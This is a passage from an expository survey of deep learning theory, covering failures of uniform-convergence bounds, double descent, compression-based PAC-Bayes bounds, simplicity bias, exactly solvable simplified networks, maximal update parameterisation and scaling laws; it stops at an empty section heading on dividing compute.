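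The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on a network's trained weights. Theorists soon produced many of these, most of them based on how large the weights are or how far they moved during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked two of them on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, m, increased, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell to about 37% of its earlier value and the bounds grew at least 4.8-fold. The weights move further when there is more data to fit, and the bounds use this distance as a measure of complexity. The mismatch was worst when the networks updated their weights after every example, and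 it was smaller with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the shortcomings of these bounds to uniform convergence, the method used to prove both them and the VC theorem. Such a proof shows that, for almost every possible training set, every network in some collection has nearly the same error on that set as on fresh data. They constructed cases where a network generalises well but no proof of this kind can show it.

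Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error was low and fell with more data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were 60,000 of them, because its boundary bent slightly around each training point.

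The altered set is an ordinary sample with correct labels, as probable as the original. A proof by uniform convergence may exclude a small share of unlucky training sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every network. Since every training set has an altered version, excluding a few can't remove the problem. The best possible bound is therefore close to 100%, even for a collection that contains only networks found by gradient descent with low test error.

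Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general have boundaries that are simple at a large scale and irregular at a fine scale. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve against model size, on the reasoning that small models miss real patterns and large ones fit accidents of the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. One was a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer, so only the second layer was trained, on 10,000 MNIST digits. With few units, the test error followed the U. It peaked when there were as many units as training examples, just enough to fit the data exactly, and at that size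 the model could not classify new digits. As they added more units, the error fell again and went below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of two features, so both weights should be 1. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The correct answers are 2 and 2.01, but a measurement error turns the second into 2.1. The only weights that fit both examples are −8 and 10. With these weights, the model gives 12 for the input (1, 2), when the right answer is 3.

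If we now add an irrelevant third feature, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The smallest set, measured by the sum of the squared weights, is about 1, 1 and 0.09, with the third weight absorbing the measurement error. For the input (1, 2) and any third feature between −1 and 1, the answer is now within 0.1 of 3. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models like this one, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest set of weights that fits.

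Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact formula for the average test error in a larger model of this type. In one of their cases, the answer depends on 100 features plus a little noise, and the learner has 40 examples and picks p of the features at random. The formula gives these values:

| Features used (p) | Average squared test error |
|---|---|
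| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

At 39, 40 and 41 features the average error is infinite. In this case the error rises from the start, so there is no first descent, but using all the features still gives the best result. This result depends on choosing the features at random. If the most important features are known in advance and used first, the best number of features is no larger than the number of examples.

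In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, with layers of varying width on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the training set. Without label noise, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau. In a large network, test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

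More training data moves the peak in test error towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up at it. In one experiment on German-to-English translation, Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a general rule based on the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. When this number is far above or far below the actual number of training examples, making the model more flexible should help. When the two are close, it may hurt. The rule is informal because they had no principled way to choose what counts as "almost perfectly" and couldn't calculate how wide the range is where more flexibility may hurt. An engineer can use the rule to anticipate the problem, but has to find exactly where it occurs by experiment.

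### Compression bounds

The bounds that failed the random-label test treat all the hypotheses in a class alike. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, instead give some hypotheses more weight in advance.

1. Before seeing the data, give every hypothesis h a share P(h), so that the shares add up to at most 1.
2. For any one hypothesis, the chance that its error on n training examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
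3. Allow hypothesis h a chance of failure of δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives a margin of √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
4. The allowances add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis has a true error no higher than its training error plus its margin. This includes whichever hypothesis the training ends up choosing.

If all networks get equal shares, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, and the bound is no better than before. Theorists therefore give larger shares to networks with short descriptions, as in Solomonoff induction. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bound can be calculated for a network trained by any method, by measuring its training error and compressed file size and putting both into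 the formula.

For 50,000 training pictures, 95% confidence and no training errors, the formula gives the following results.

| Contents of the file | Size in bits | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million uncompressed 32-bit weights | 53 million | 1,900% |
| A network that has memorised random labels | at least 166,000 | 107% or more |
| A network that compresses to 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 24% |
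| A network that compresses to 490 bytes | 3,920 | 16.5% |

A bound above 100% is vacuous, because no error rate can be higher than that. The second row follows because a random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits to record, and nobody can compress 50,000 such choices. The bound is therefore vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, as it should be, and can be informative for a network of the same architecture that has learned real ones. Wilson reports that in 2017 Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on MNIST with the true labels and a vacuous one with noisy labels.

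Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Under the simple formula above, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 490 bytes to get that bound. If compressing a network changes its answers, the guarantee applies only to the compressed version. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that earlier bounds on modified networks had worked because the modification removed the fine irregularities that make uniform convergence fail.

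A test set measures a network's performance far more precisely than the compression bound does. With 10,000 fresh pictures and the same level of confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The bound also can't forecast performance before training, since it requires a trained network to compress. It is useful as an explanation because it shows that fitting the data with a network that has a short description is enough for good performance, however many weights the network started with.

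Proving bounds for language models took extra mathematics, because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text depend on one another. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) obtained non-vacuous bounds by storing each weight in four bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) improved on these bounds with a compression method that uses training data generated by the models themselves. Its bounds improved with model size, in step with the test loss, for models each trained on one pass through two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even an idealised version of the older method was competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size.

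*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to a later stage of training, in which a language model learns by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the new one from the changes to the weights, so only the changes need compressing.

### Wilson's argument

Wilson uses these bounds to argue that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised networks don't require a new theory of generalisation. He also argues that they aren't unique to neural networks, and notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989.

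His main example is a polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x but 32,768 on x¹⁵. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is that line, because any other that fits them has a larger penalty. When the points are random, it uses as many high powers as are needed to fit them. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it rules nothing out. He compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic, on three problems and with training sets of various sizes. The penalised one did as well as the others or better every time.

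A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that similarly favours smooth functions, reproduced the result with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fitted all the labels and still predicted reasonably well. This is good evidence that benign overfitting can occur without layers or gradient descent.

Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning as a whole is understood. A person chose the penalty in the polynomial, but a neural network's bias towards compressible solutions is a by-product of its architecture and training. He regards it as an open question why this bias seems stronger in larger networks. He also lists properties that set neural networks apart, above all their ability to learn their own features and the wide range of problems on which a single architecture succeeds.

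Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that explanations of this kind are incomplete. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a whole class of models with good generalisation, for any data. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and they know of no comparable theorem for that. They accept that compression bounds apply to individual models, but such a bound is small only if the models that fit the data are also compressible, which depends on the data and the choice of encoding.

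The objection affects how much the bounds explain, but not their validity, because the theorem holds for any shares that the user fixes in advance. A small file and a low training error imply a low test error, but the theorem doesn't show that photographs of ships and frogs will lead to a small file. The compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that real data usually do. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to how people collect and organise datasets, which could make simple patterns easier to find.

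### The preference for simple functions

Researchers can measure a network's built-in bias directly if the network is small enough. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), an Oxford study later published in *Nature Communications*, did so with Boolean functions, which take a row of zeros and ones and return a single 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are 128 possible rows, and so 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers gave a network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this many times. Simple functions came up repeatedly, although the same function would almost never have appeared twice if all were equally likely. The researchers judged simplicity by how far a standard method could compress the list of 128 outputs.

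The study's appendix connects this measurement with the PAC-Bayes bounds. Suppose random weights produce a certain function once in a thousand draws, and the function fits 64 training examples without error. If that frequency is used as the function's share, the bound for error-free fits limits its error rate on new examples to (ln 1000 + ln 20) / 64, or about 15%, with 95% confidence. If all 2¹²⁸ functions had equal shares, the same formula would give 143%.

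Not every network prefers simple functions. When the researchers drew the starting weights from a wide enough range, the network entered what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which a small change to the input can completely change the output. The preference weakened, and after training the network did worse on simple targets. The preference also doesn't help when the target is complicated, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. It is much harder to measure in a network that classifies photographs, because there are so many possible functions that random draws would hardly ever repeat one.

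Experiments with random weights also help show how much generalisation depends on gradient descent. Wilson cites a 2022 study in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. One explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this is a consequence of the bias towards simple functions and can't be a separate explanation. Whether a setting generalises depends on the function the network is supposed to learn, so the training set alone can't determine what share of the settings that fit it will generalise.

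A preference for simple rules can also lead a learner to rely on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as sending the labels in the shortest possible message, which consists of a description of a rule followed by corrections. Suppose that pictures of boats usually show water. The rule "water means boat" might take 100 bits to describe and need 0.5 bits of corrections per picture, while a rule about the shapes of boats might take 1,000 bits and need 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter message up to 2,250 pictures, and the rule about shapes does after that. Marty and colleagues found that as the amount of data grew, neural networks changed the features they relied on in the same order as an ideal compressor.

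This evidence supports the view that a network generalises when its inductive bias suits the data, but researchers still disagree about how to define that bias. One natural definition is a preference for small weights, which explains double descent in linear models, but Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample. They fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method and got a test error of 1.2%, with a weight norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 220. After a standard transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. Small weights also failed in the first section's example with wx + b, where the smallest weights that fitted, w = 1 and b = 1, gave the wrong answer at x = 3.

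Flatness is another candidate. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and flat solutions tend to be easier to compress. But rescaling a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing its outputs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead fits a polynomial to the trained network and measures the polynomial's effective degree. Across several architectures and datasets, this tracked generalisation more closely than flatness did. However, the degree is measured after training, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent reached that solution, and proofs that gradient descent prefers one kind of solution mostly cover linear models and other restricted cases.

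## Simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly

In some restricted cases, theorists can calculate the result of training before it starts. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the ideal as an exact solution for the training and test error at every moment, for networks of any depth and data with any structure. Nobody has found such a solution, so theorists simplify the network, the data or both until they can solve the equations, and then check whether the solution describes more realistic networks.

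### Deep linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks without activation functions. Extra layers add nothing to what such a network can compute, but they still complicate its training.

The smallest case is the two-layer network from the first section, which outputs vw when x = 1. If the correct output is s, the loss is ½(s − vw)².

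1. The slopes of the loss are −v(s − vw) for w and −w(s − vw) for v. If the steps are very small, the weights change smoothly, with dw/dt = v(s − vw) and dv/dt = w(s − vw). Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate.
2. Let a = vw be the strength that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, da/dt = v(dw/dt) + w(dv/dt) = (v² + w²)(s − a).
3. The equations in step 1 make v² and w² grow at the same rate. If v and w start equal, they stay equal, and v² + w² = 2a.

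The result is da/dt = 2a(s − a). Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, the network has half learned the pattern at t = ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / (2s). For a₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.75 when s = 4 and about 2.3 when s = 1.

| Time | a, if s = 4 | a, if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
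| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

A one-layer network would follow da/dt = s − a and would learn half of each pattern by t ≈ 0.7, regardless of the pattern's strength. The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns first.

A larger linear network learns many patterns at once. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern connects one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has its own strength s. Saxe and colleagues proved that every pattern follows the equation above, independently of the others, if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the steps are very small, and the starting weights line up with the patterns. If the middle layer has only ten units, the network learns only the ten strongest patterns.

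Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, which they generated from a branching tree, much as related species inherit traits. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, although their weights did not line up with the patterns. A network with a nonlinear activation function also stayed close to the curves, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

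The order of learning is a form of inductive bias. If the weak pattern (s = 1 in the table) were an accident of the sample, stopping training at t = 1.5 would keep nearly all of the strong pattern but only a sixth of the weak one. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proposed this bias to explain why networks generalise, and that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen the bias.

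Saxe and colleagues also showed that a linear network's learning time does not grow with its depth if each layer's starting weights form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it. Ordinary random weights don't give this result. Orthogonal weights of the right overall size also helped signals pass backward through deep nonlinear networks.

### Infinitely wide networks

Deep linear networks are linear in the data and nonlinear in the parameters. Theorists can also do the reverse, keeping the activation functions and making the output linear in the parameters. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so if no weight moves far during training, the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. It is close to the starting output plus, for each weight, the change in that weight times the slope of the output with respect to it. These slopes depend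 on the input x in a complicated way, but they stay fixed during training, so training amounts to linear regression with the slopes as the features.

In a very wide network, the weights barely need to change. One example is a network with n middle units and no activation function, where unit i has two weights, wᵢ and vᵢ. Its answer to x = 1 is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over all the units, divided by √n. (A sum of n random terms of size 1 typically has a size of about √n, so dividing by √n keeps the answer at a reasonable size.) Every weight starts at 1 or −1. The two weights have the same sign in half of the units and opposite signs in the other half, so the answer starts at 0. If the right answer is 1, gradient descent strengthens the units whose signs agree and weakens the rest. Each weight has to change by about 5% in a network with 100 units, but only by about 0.05% in one with a million, because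 many more small changes add up.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, summarises such a network. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = the sum, over all parameters, of (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′).

The kernel measures how much a training step on x changes the answer at x′. In the example it equals 2xx′, so a step that raises the answer at x = 1 by 0.1 raises the answer at x = 3 by 0.3. When x and x′ are both 1, the kernel is 2, so the gap between the answer and the target shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). The gap decays steadily, as in the one-weight machine, without the slow start of a deep linear network.

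Theorists can compute the kernel K from the architecture and the range of the starting weights, without training the network. After training by gradient descent with small steps and a squared loss, the network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts each new case from its similarity to the training cases, as measured by K. The architecture affects these predictions only through K, so theorists can study an architecture's inductive bias by studying its kernel.

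### Predicting the test error

Since the wide network performs linear regression, theorists can predict its test error from formulas for linear regression. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived such formulas for a large family of models in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024; published in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics*, 2026).

Their starting point is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features and adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that feature i has variance vᵢ. With unlimited data, ridge regression would learn a fraction vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ) of the true weight of feature i. With only P examples, the average result is the same, except that a larger number κ takes the place of λ. This number is the solution of

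κ = λ + (κ/P) × the sum of vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) over all features.

Physicists call this renormalisation. The random fluctuations of a finite sample drop out of the calculation, and their effect appears as a changed value of one parameter. Suppose there are 200 features of variance 1, 100 examples and no penalty (λ = 0). The equation then gives κ = 1. On average, this overparameterised model learns weights half their true size, as it would with unlimited data and a penalty of 1.

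When the features differ in variance, κ acts as a soft threshold. With κ = 1, the model learns 90% of the weight of a feature with variance 9, and 10% of the weight of one with variance 1/9. The expected test error is then

(the squared error from the unlearned parts + the noise) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the sum of the squared fractions divided by P. With no penalty, γ reaches 1 when there are as many examples as features, which produces the peak in double descent. In the example with 200 features, the fractions are all one half, so γ is 200 × ¼ / 100 = 0.5. If the true weights account for a variance of 1 in the answers and noise adds 0.1, the predicted error is (0.25 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.7.

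Earlier researchers had found many of these formulas by longer methods, but Atanasov and colleagues derived them in a few lines with the S-transform, a tool for describing products of large random matrices. Here the S-transform is κ/λ, the factor by which the penalty grows. Its square is the ratio of test error to training error, so if λ is 0.1 and κ is 0.2, the test error is about four times the training error. Atanasov and colleagues also found that random features limit how fast the error falls as data are added, sometimes even when the model has many more parameters than examples.

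For a wide network, the method goes as follows.

1. Calculate the NTK from the architecture.
2. Split it into independent components, given the distribution of inputs. These take the place of the features, and their strengths take the place of the variances.
3. Solve the equation for κ.
4. Work out how much of each component the network will miss, and add up the errors.

Predicting the outcome this way requires knowing the distribution of inputs and the function the network is meant to learn. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions match experiments on linearised networks. With realistic image data, the strongest components are simple functions, which explains why these networks learn simple functions from few examples.

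The work explains models with fixed features, whereas a language model learns its own. The German magazine Spektrum nevertheless reported it with the headline claim that the riddle of AI language models had been solved (*ChatGPT, Claude und Co*). In Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*, Zavatone-Veth more modestly describes the model as simple enough to solve, yet able to reproduce several key phenomena of large networks.

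### Rules and facts

A network has to learn some things that don't follow from any rule. English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but "went" has to be memorised. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová worked out when a learner can master a rule and its exceptions together.

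Each input is a long list of random numbers. Most labels follow a hidden rule: the label is the sign, plus or minus, of a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. The remaining share of labels, ε, are chosen by coin toss and stand for facts. The learner can't tell the two kinds of label apart. The facts are therefore the same in training as the label noise in Zhang's experiments, but here the learner also has to reproduce them.

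A linear model can't do both. Whatever the penalty on its weights, it either forgets many of the facts or does badly on new cases. Kernel methods can do better, and when there are many inputs and examples, only two properties of the kernel affect the result. One is the strength of its linear part, μ₁, which serves to learn the rule. The other is the strength of its nonlinear part, μ⋆, which leaves room to store facts. For a squared loss, the best ratio is

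μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If 10% of the labels are facts, this ratio is about 1.03. A kernel with this ratio and almost no penalty recalls every fact and still predicts new cases as well as any kernel in the family. If the ratio is higher, the penalty that gives the best predictions makes the learner forget some facts. If it is lower, the learner recalls the facts but predicts worse. The ratio is about 1.66 for the kernel of a wide network with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and about 3.25 for one with erf, a smooth S-shaped function. This agrees with the calculated error curves, in which the ReLU network stores nearly all the facts with little loss of accuracy on new cases and the erf network does not.

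When 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best such kernel gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner that knew how the data were generated. The gap widens with more data, because halving the error takes four times as much data for the kernel but only twice as much for the ideal learner. Nobody knows whether any network can match the ideal rate and also remember the facts.

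Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats and dogs had their true labels, and a fifth of the training pictures were cars with random labels. Fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, but the theory didn't predict the details. The theory implies that many kernels should do equally well when each is used with its best penalty. With photographs, one setting of the kernel did better than the others.

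The result changed when the network learned its own features. The researchers trained a four-layer image network on 6,144 of the pictures, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave the assigned label for all 1,228 cars. With random features, the best version failed to give the assigned label for a substantial fraction of them. The theory covers only fixed features, so it doesn't explain how training found such good features.

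### Lazy and rich training

A network is in the lazy regime when its weights barely change during training. Its middle layers keep the random features they started with, and only the way the network combines those features changes. This rules out feature learning, which at a minimum requires the middle units to respond differently to the same input after training. Networks used in practice often need fewer examples than lazy ones to reach the same error, so predictions based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) tend to overestimate their error.

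Width alone does not make a network lazy. If we divide the sum by n instead of √n in the example with n units, the output is less sensitive to each weight, so the weights have to move further to raise the answer from 0 to 1. Weights in the units whose signs agree grow by about 55%, and the others shrink by about 36%, however many units there are. Training therefore changes the middle layer noticeably. Researchers call this the rich regime.

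The same choice exists in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a student network with 200 middle units learns to imitate a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by a small factor, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the teacher used. With a factor 300 times larger, the weights hardly moved but the training loss still fell, so someone who looked only at the loss could miss the difference.

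The lazy regime has some practical relevance. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt a trained language model with a little further training, is close to linear, although the original training is not.

### Choosing the learning rate for a wide network

The analysis of wide networks has also produced a method for setting hyperparameters. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so an engineer can't find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, showed that the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, makes this possible. μP sets how each layer's starting weights and learning rate scale with width, so that every layer learns at a useful speed.

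The simplest example is a network with n middle units whose output is the sum of vᵢuᵢx. The input weights uᵢ start at a size of about 1. Under the standard rules, the output weights vᵢ start at about 1/√n.

1. A step of gradient descent changes each vᵢ by θuᵢ and each uᵢ by θvᵢ, times the learning rate. The number θ depends on the error and the input but not on the width.
2. For an input of x = 1, the changes in the output weights alter the answer by θ times the sum of the uᵢ², which is about θn.
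3. The changes in the input weights alter it by θ times the sum of the vᵢ², which is about θ.

With 1,000 units, and leaving out a minor term in which both changes multiply, one step has these effects on the answer:

| Rules | Effect of output weights | Effect of input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 1,000θ | θ |
| Standard, learning rate 1/1,000 | θ | 0.001θ |
| μP | θ | θ |

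With a learning rate of 1, each training step changes the output more in a wider network. Lowering the rate for the whole network prevents this, but then the input weights contribute almost nothing to the change and the network hardly learns any features. Under μP, the output weights in a network of width n start at about 1/n and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the input weights have a learning rate of n. Both layers then contribute equally at any width.

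Under these rules, the network's behaviour approaches a limit as the width grows, so the best settings should approach a limit too. Yang and colleagues compare this to multiplying the sum of n random terms by a chosen number c. For the result to have a typical size of 1, c must be 0.1 for 100 terms and 0.01 for 10,000. But if we write c as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so someone who finds it for 100 terms can reuse it for any larger number.

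Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 works best for a network with two middle layers of 128 units each, and an engineer wants to train a version with 8,192 units per layer, 64 times as wide. For plain gradient descent, μP sets the rate to 6.4 for the first layer of weights, 0.1 for the middle one and about 0.0016 for the last. It also makes the starting weights of the last layer 64 times smaller. Other update rules need different scalings. When Yang and colleagues trained networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, the best base rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Under the standard rules, the best rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, and the small network's rate gave very bad results in the large one.

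They went on to tune small language models and copy the settings to much larger ones.

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Result with copied settings | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Score of 35.33 | 35.00, tuned directly with the same computing budget |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss of 1.683 | 1.731, with published settings |
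| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss of 1.98 | 2.03, with original settings |

Higher scores are better for the translation model, and the scores shown are medians over 25 repeats of the search. When Yang and colleagues instead copied settings under the standard rules, training failed for both the translation model and BERT-large. Tuning for GPT-3 took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

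Yang and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the GPT-3 comparison, which make it less clean evidence than the results from the smaller models. By mistake, the comparison model handled word positions differently, and numerical problems forced them to train the μP model with more precise arithmetic. The μP model did better on most of the tests they highlight, but worse on one that gave it several worked examples first.

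The theory justifies copying the learning rate and the size of the starting weights from a narrow network to a wide one. In experiments that the theory doesn't cover, Yang and colleagues found that many settings also carry over to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, within limits. For example, the best size of the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer in general, because they depend on the amount of data as well as model size.

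μP is probably the clearest case in which theory has set a hyperparameter of large networks, but it determines only how the learning rate should change with width. Someone still has to find the rate itself by training small models. Yang and colleagues also point out that they can't explain why the method is useful. The best learning rate must settle down at a modest width, or copying it would fail. The loss must keep improving well beyond that width, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Both happen in practice, and the theory doesn't say why.

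### Networks that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters

Deep linear networks can't represent complicated functions and lazy networks can't learn features, whereas real networks do both. The first open problem that Simon and colleagues list is therefore to find a solvable model that is nonlinear in both the data and the parameters.

Researchers have solved parts of this problem. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses nonlinear networks with any fixed number of layers and widths proportional to the input dimension. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student network with the same architecture learns from these examples. The number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, as it roughly is for large language models. With less data, such a network may behave like a kernel method.

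Researchers have calculated the lowest error that any student network could reach with a given amount of data from a teacher network. When data are scarce, the best student only approximates the teacher. Beyond a certain amount of data, its units begin to specialise, each matching an individual unit of the teacher, and its error falls below what fixed features achieve. In one test, a student that could specialise outperformed a random-feature model with about three times as many parameters. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input specialise first.

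This calculation assumes an ideal student, which is given everything about the teacher except its weights and takes into account every setting of them that could explain the data. Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claims about how training proceeds. In their experiments, practical training methods sometimes got stuck at worse solutions, depending on the teacher's output weights. In Foffano's *How AI Learns*, Rudy Skerk, one of Barbier's co-authors, describes the result as the best possible performance on a very specific task and says the team now plans to find out whether practical training methods can reach it.

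*Gibbs Measures from Deep Shaped Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) finds that, in a related ideal setting, whether a network learns features depends on the number of layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. If this ratio shrinks towards zero as the network grows, the network acts as a kernel method with fixed features. If it stays above zero, the data reshape the features, and the paper gives approximate formulas for the result.

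*A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) gives a small example of such a solution. Noa Rubin and collaborators studied a network with two trainable layers and a target that depends on a single direction in the data. At first the weights of the middle units point in all directions equally. At a critical point, the weights of a group of units abruptly line up with the useful direction. The whole calculation reduces to one number per unit, which measures how closely the unit's weights match that direction.

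This reduction is possible because the researchers chose a target with one relevant direction. Other solvable nonlinear models also depend on special targets, on random inputs with simple statistics, or on activation functions that square their input. Simon and colleagues conclude that each describes only part of nonlinear learning and that no common framework connects the models. To predict a language model's training this way, a theorist would need to solve the equations for gradient descent itself and to have a mathematical description of text to put into them.

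## Regularities measured across many training runs

Nobody can yet calculate a language model's loss from its code and data, but researchers can train many smaller models, measure the loss of each and look for a pattern. The patterns are often simple, and engineers rely on them to plan large training runs. Astronomers relied on Kepler's laws of planetary motion in much the same way before Newton explained them. Researchers can now partly explain a few of the patterns in deep learning, and they have several conflicting explanations for the best-known one.

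### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula, usually a power law, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. If loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, then doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−α), however large N already is.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of processor time to train networks on increasingly large portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, but far more slowly than theorists had expected. Most theories gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1, while the measured exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35.

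| Exponent | Source | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | Theory | 4 times |
| 0.35 | Steepest measured | 7 times |
| 0.128 | Measured for translation | 225 times |
| 0.07 | Shallowest measured | 20,000 times |

Better architectures lowered the error by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The power law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at an irreducible minimum, because some outcomes can't be predicted from the input.

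Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and its position). When data were plentiful, the loss followed

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters. The fitted formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion, a reduction of about 5%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Loss also fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and of compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

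### Dividing compute between model and data

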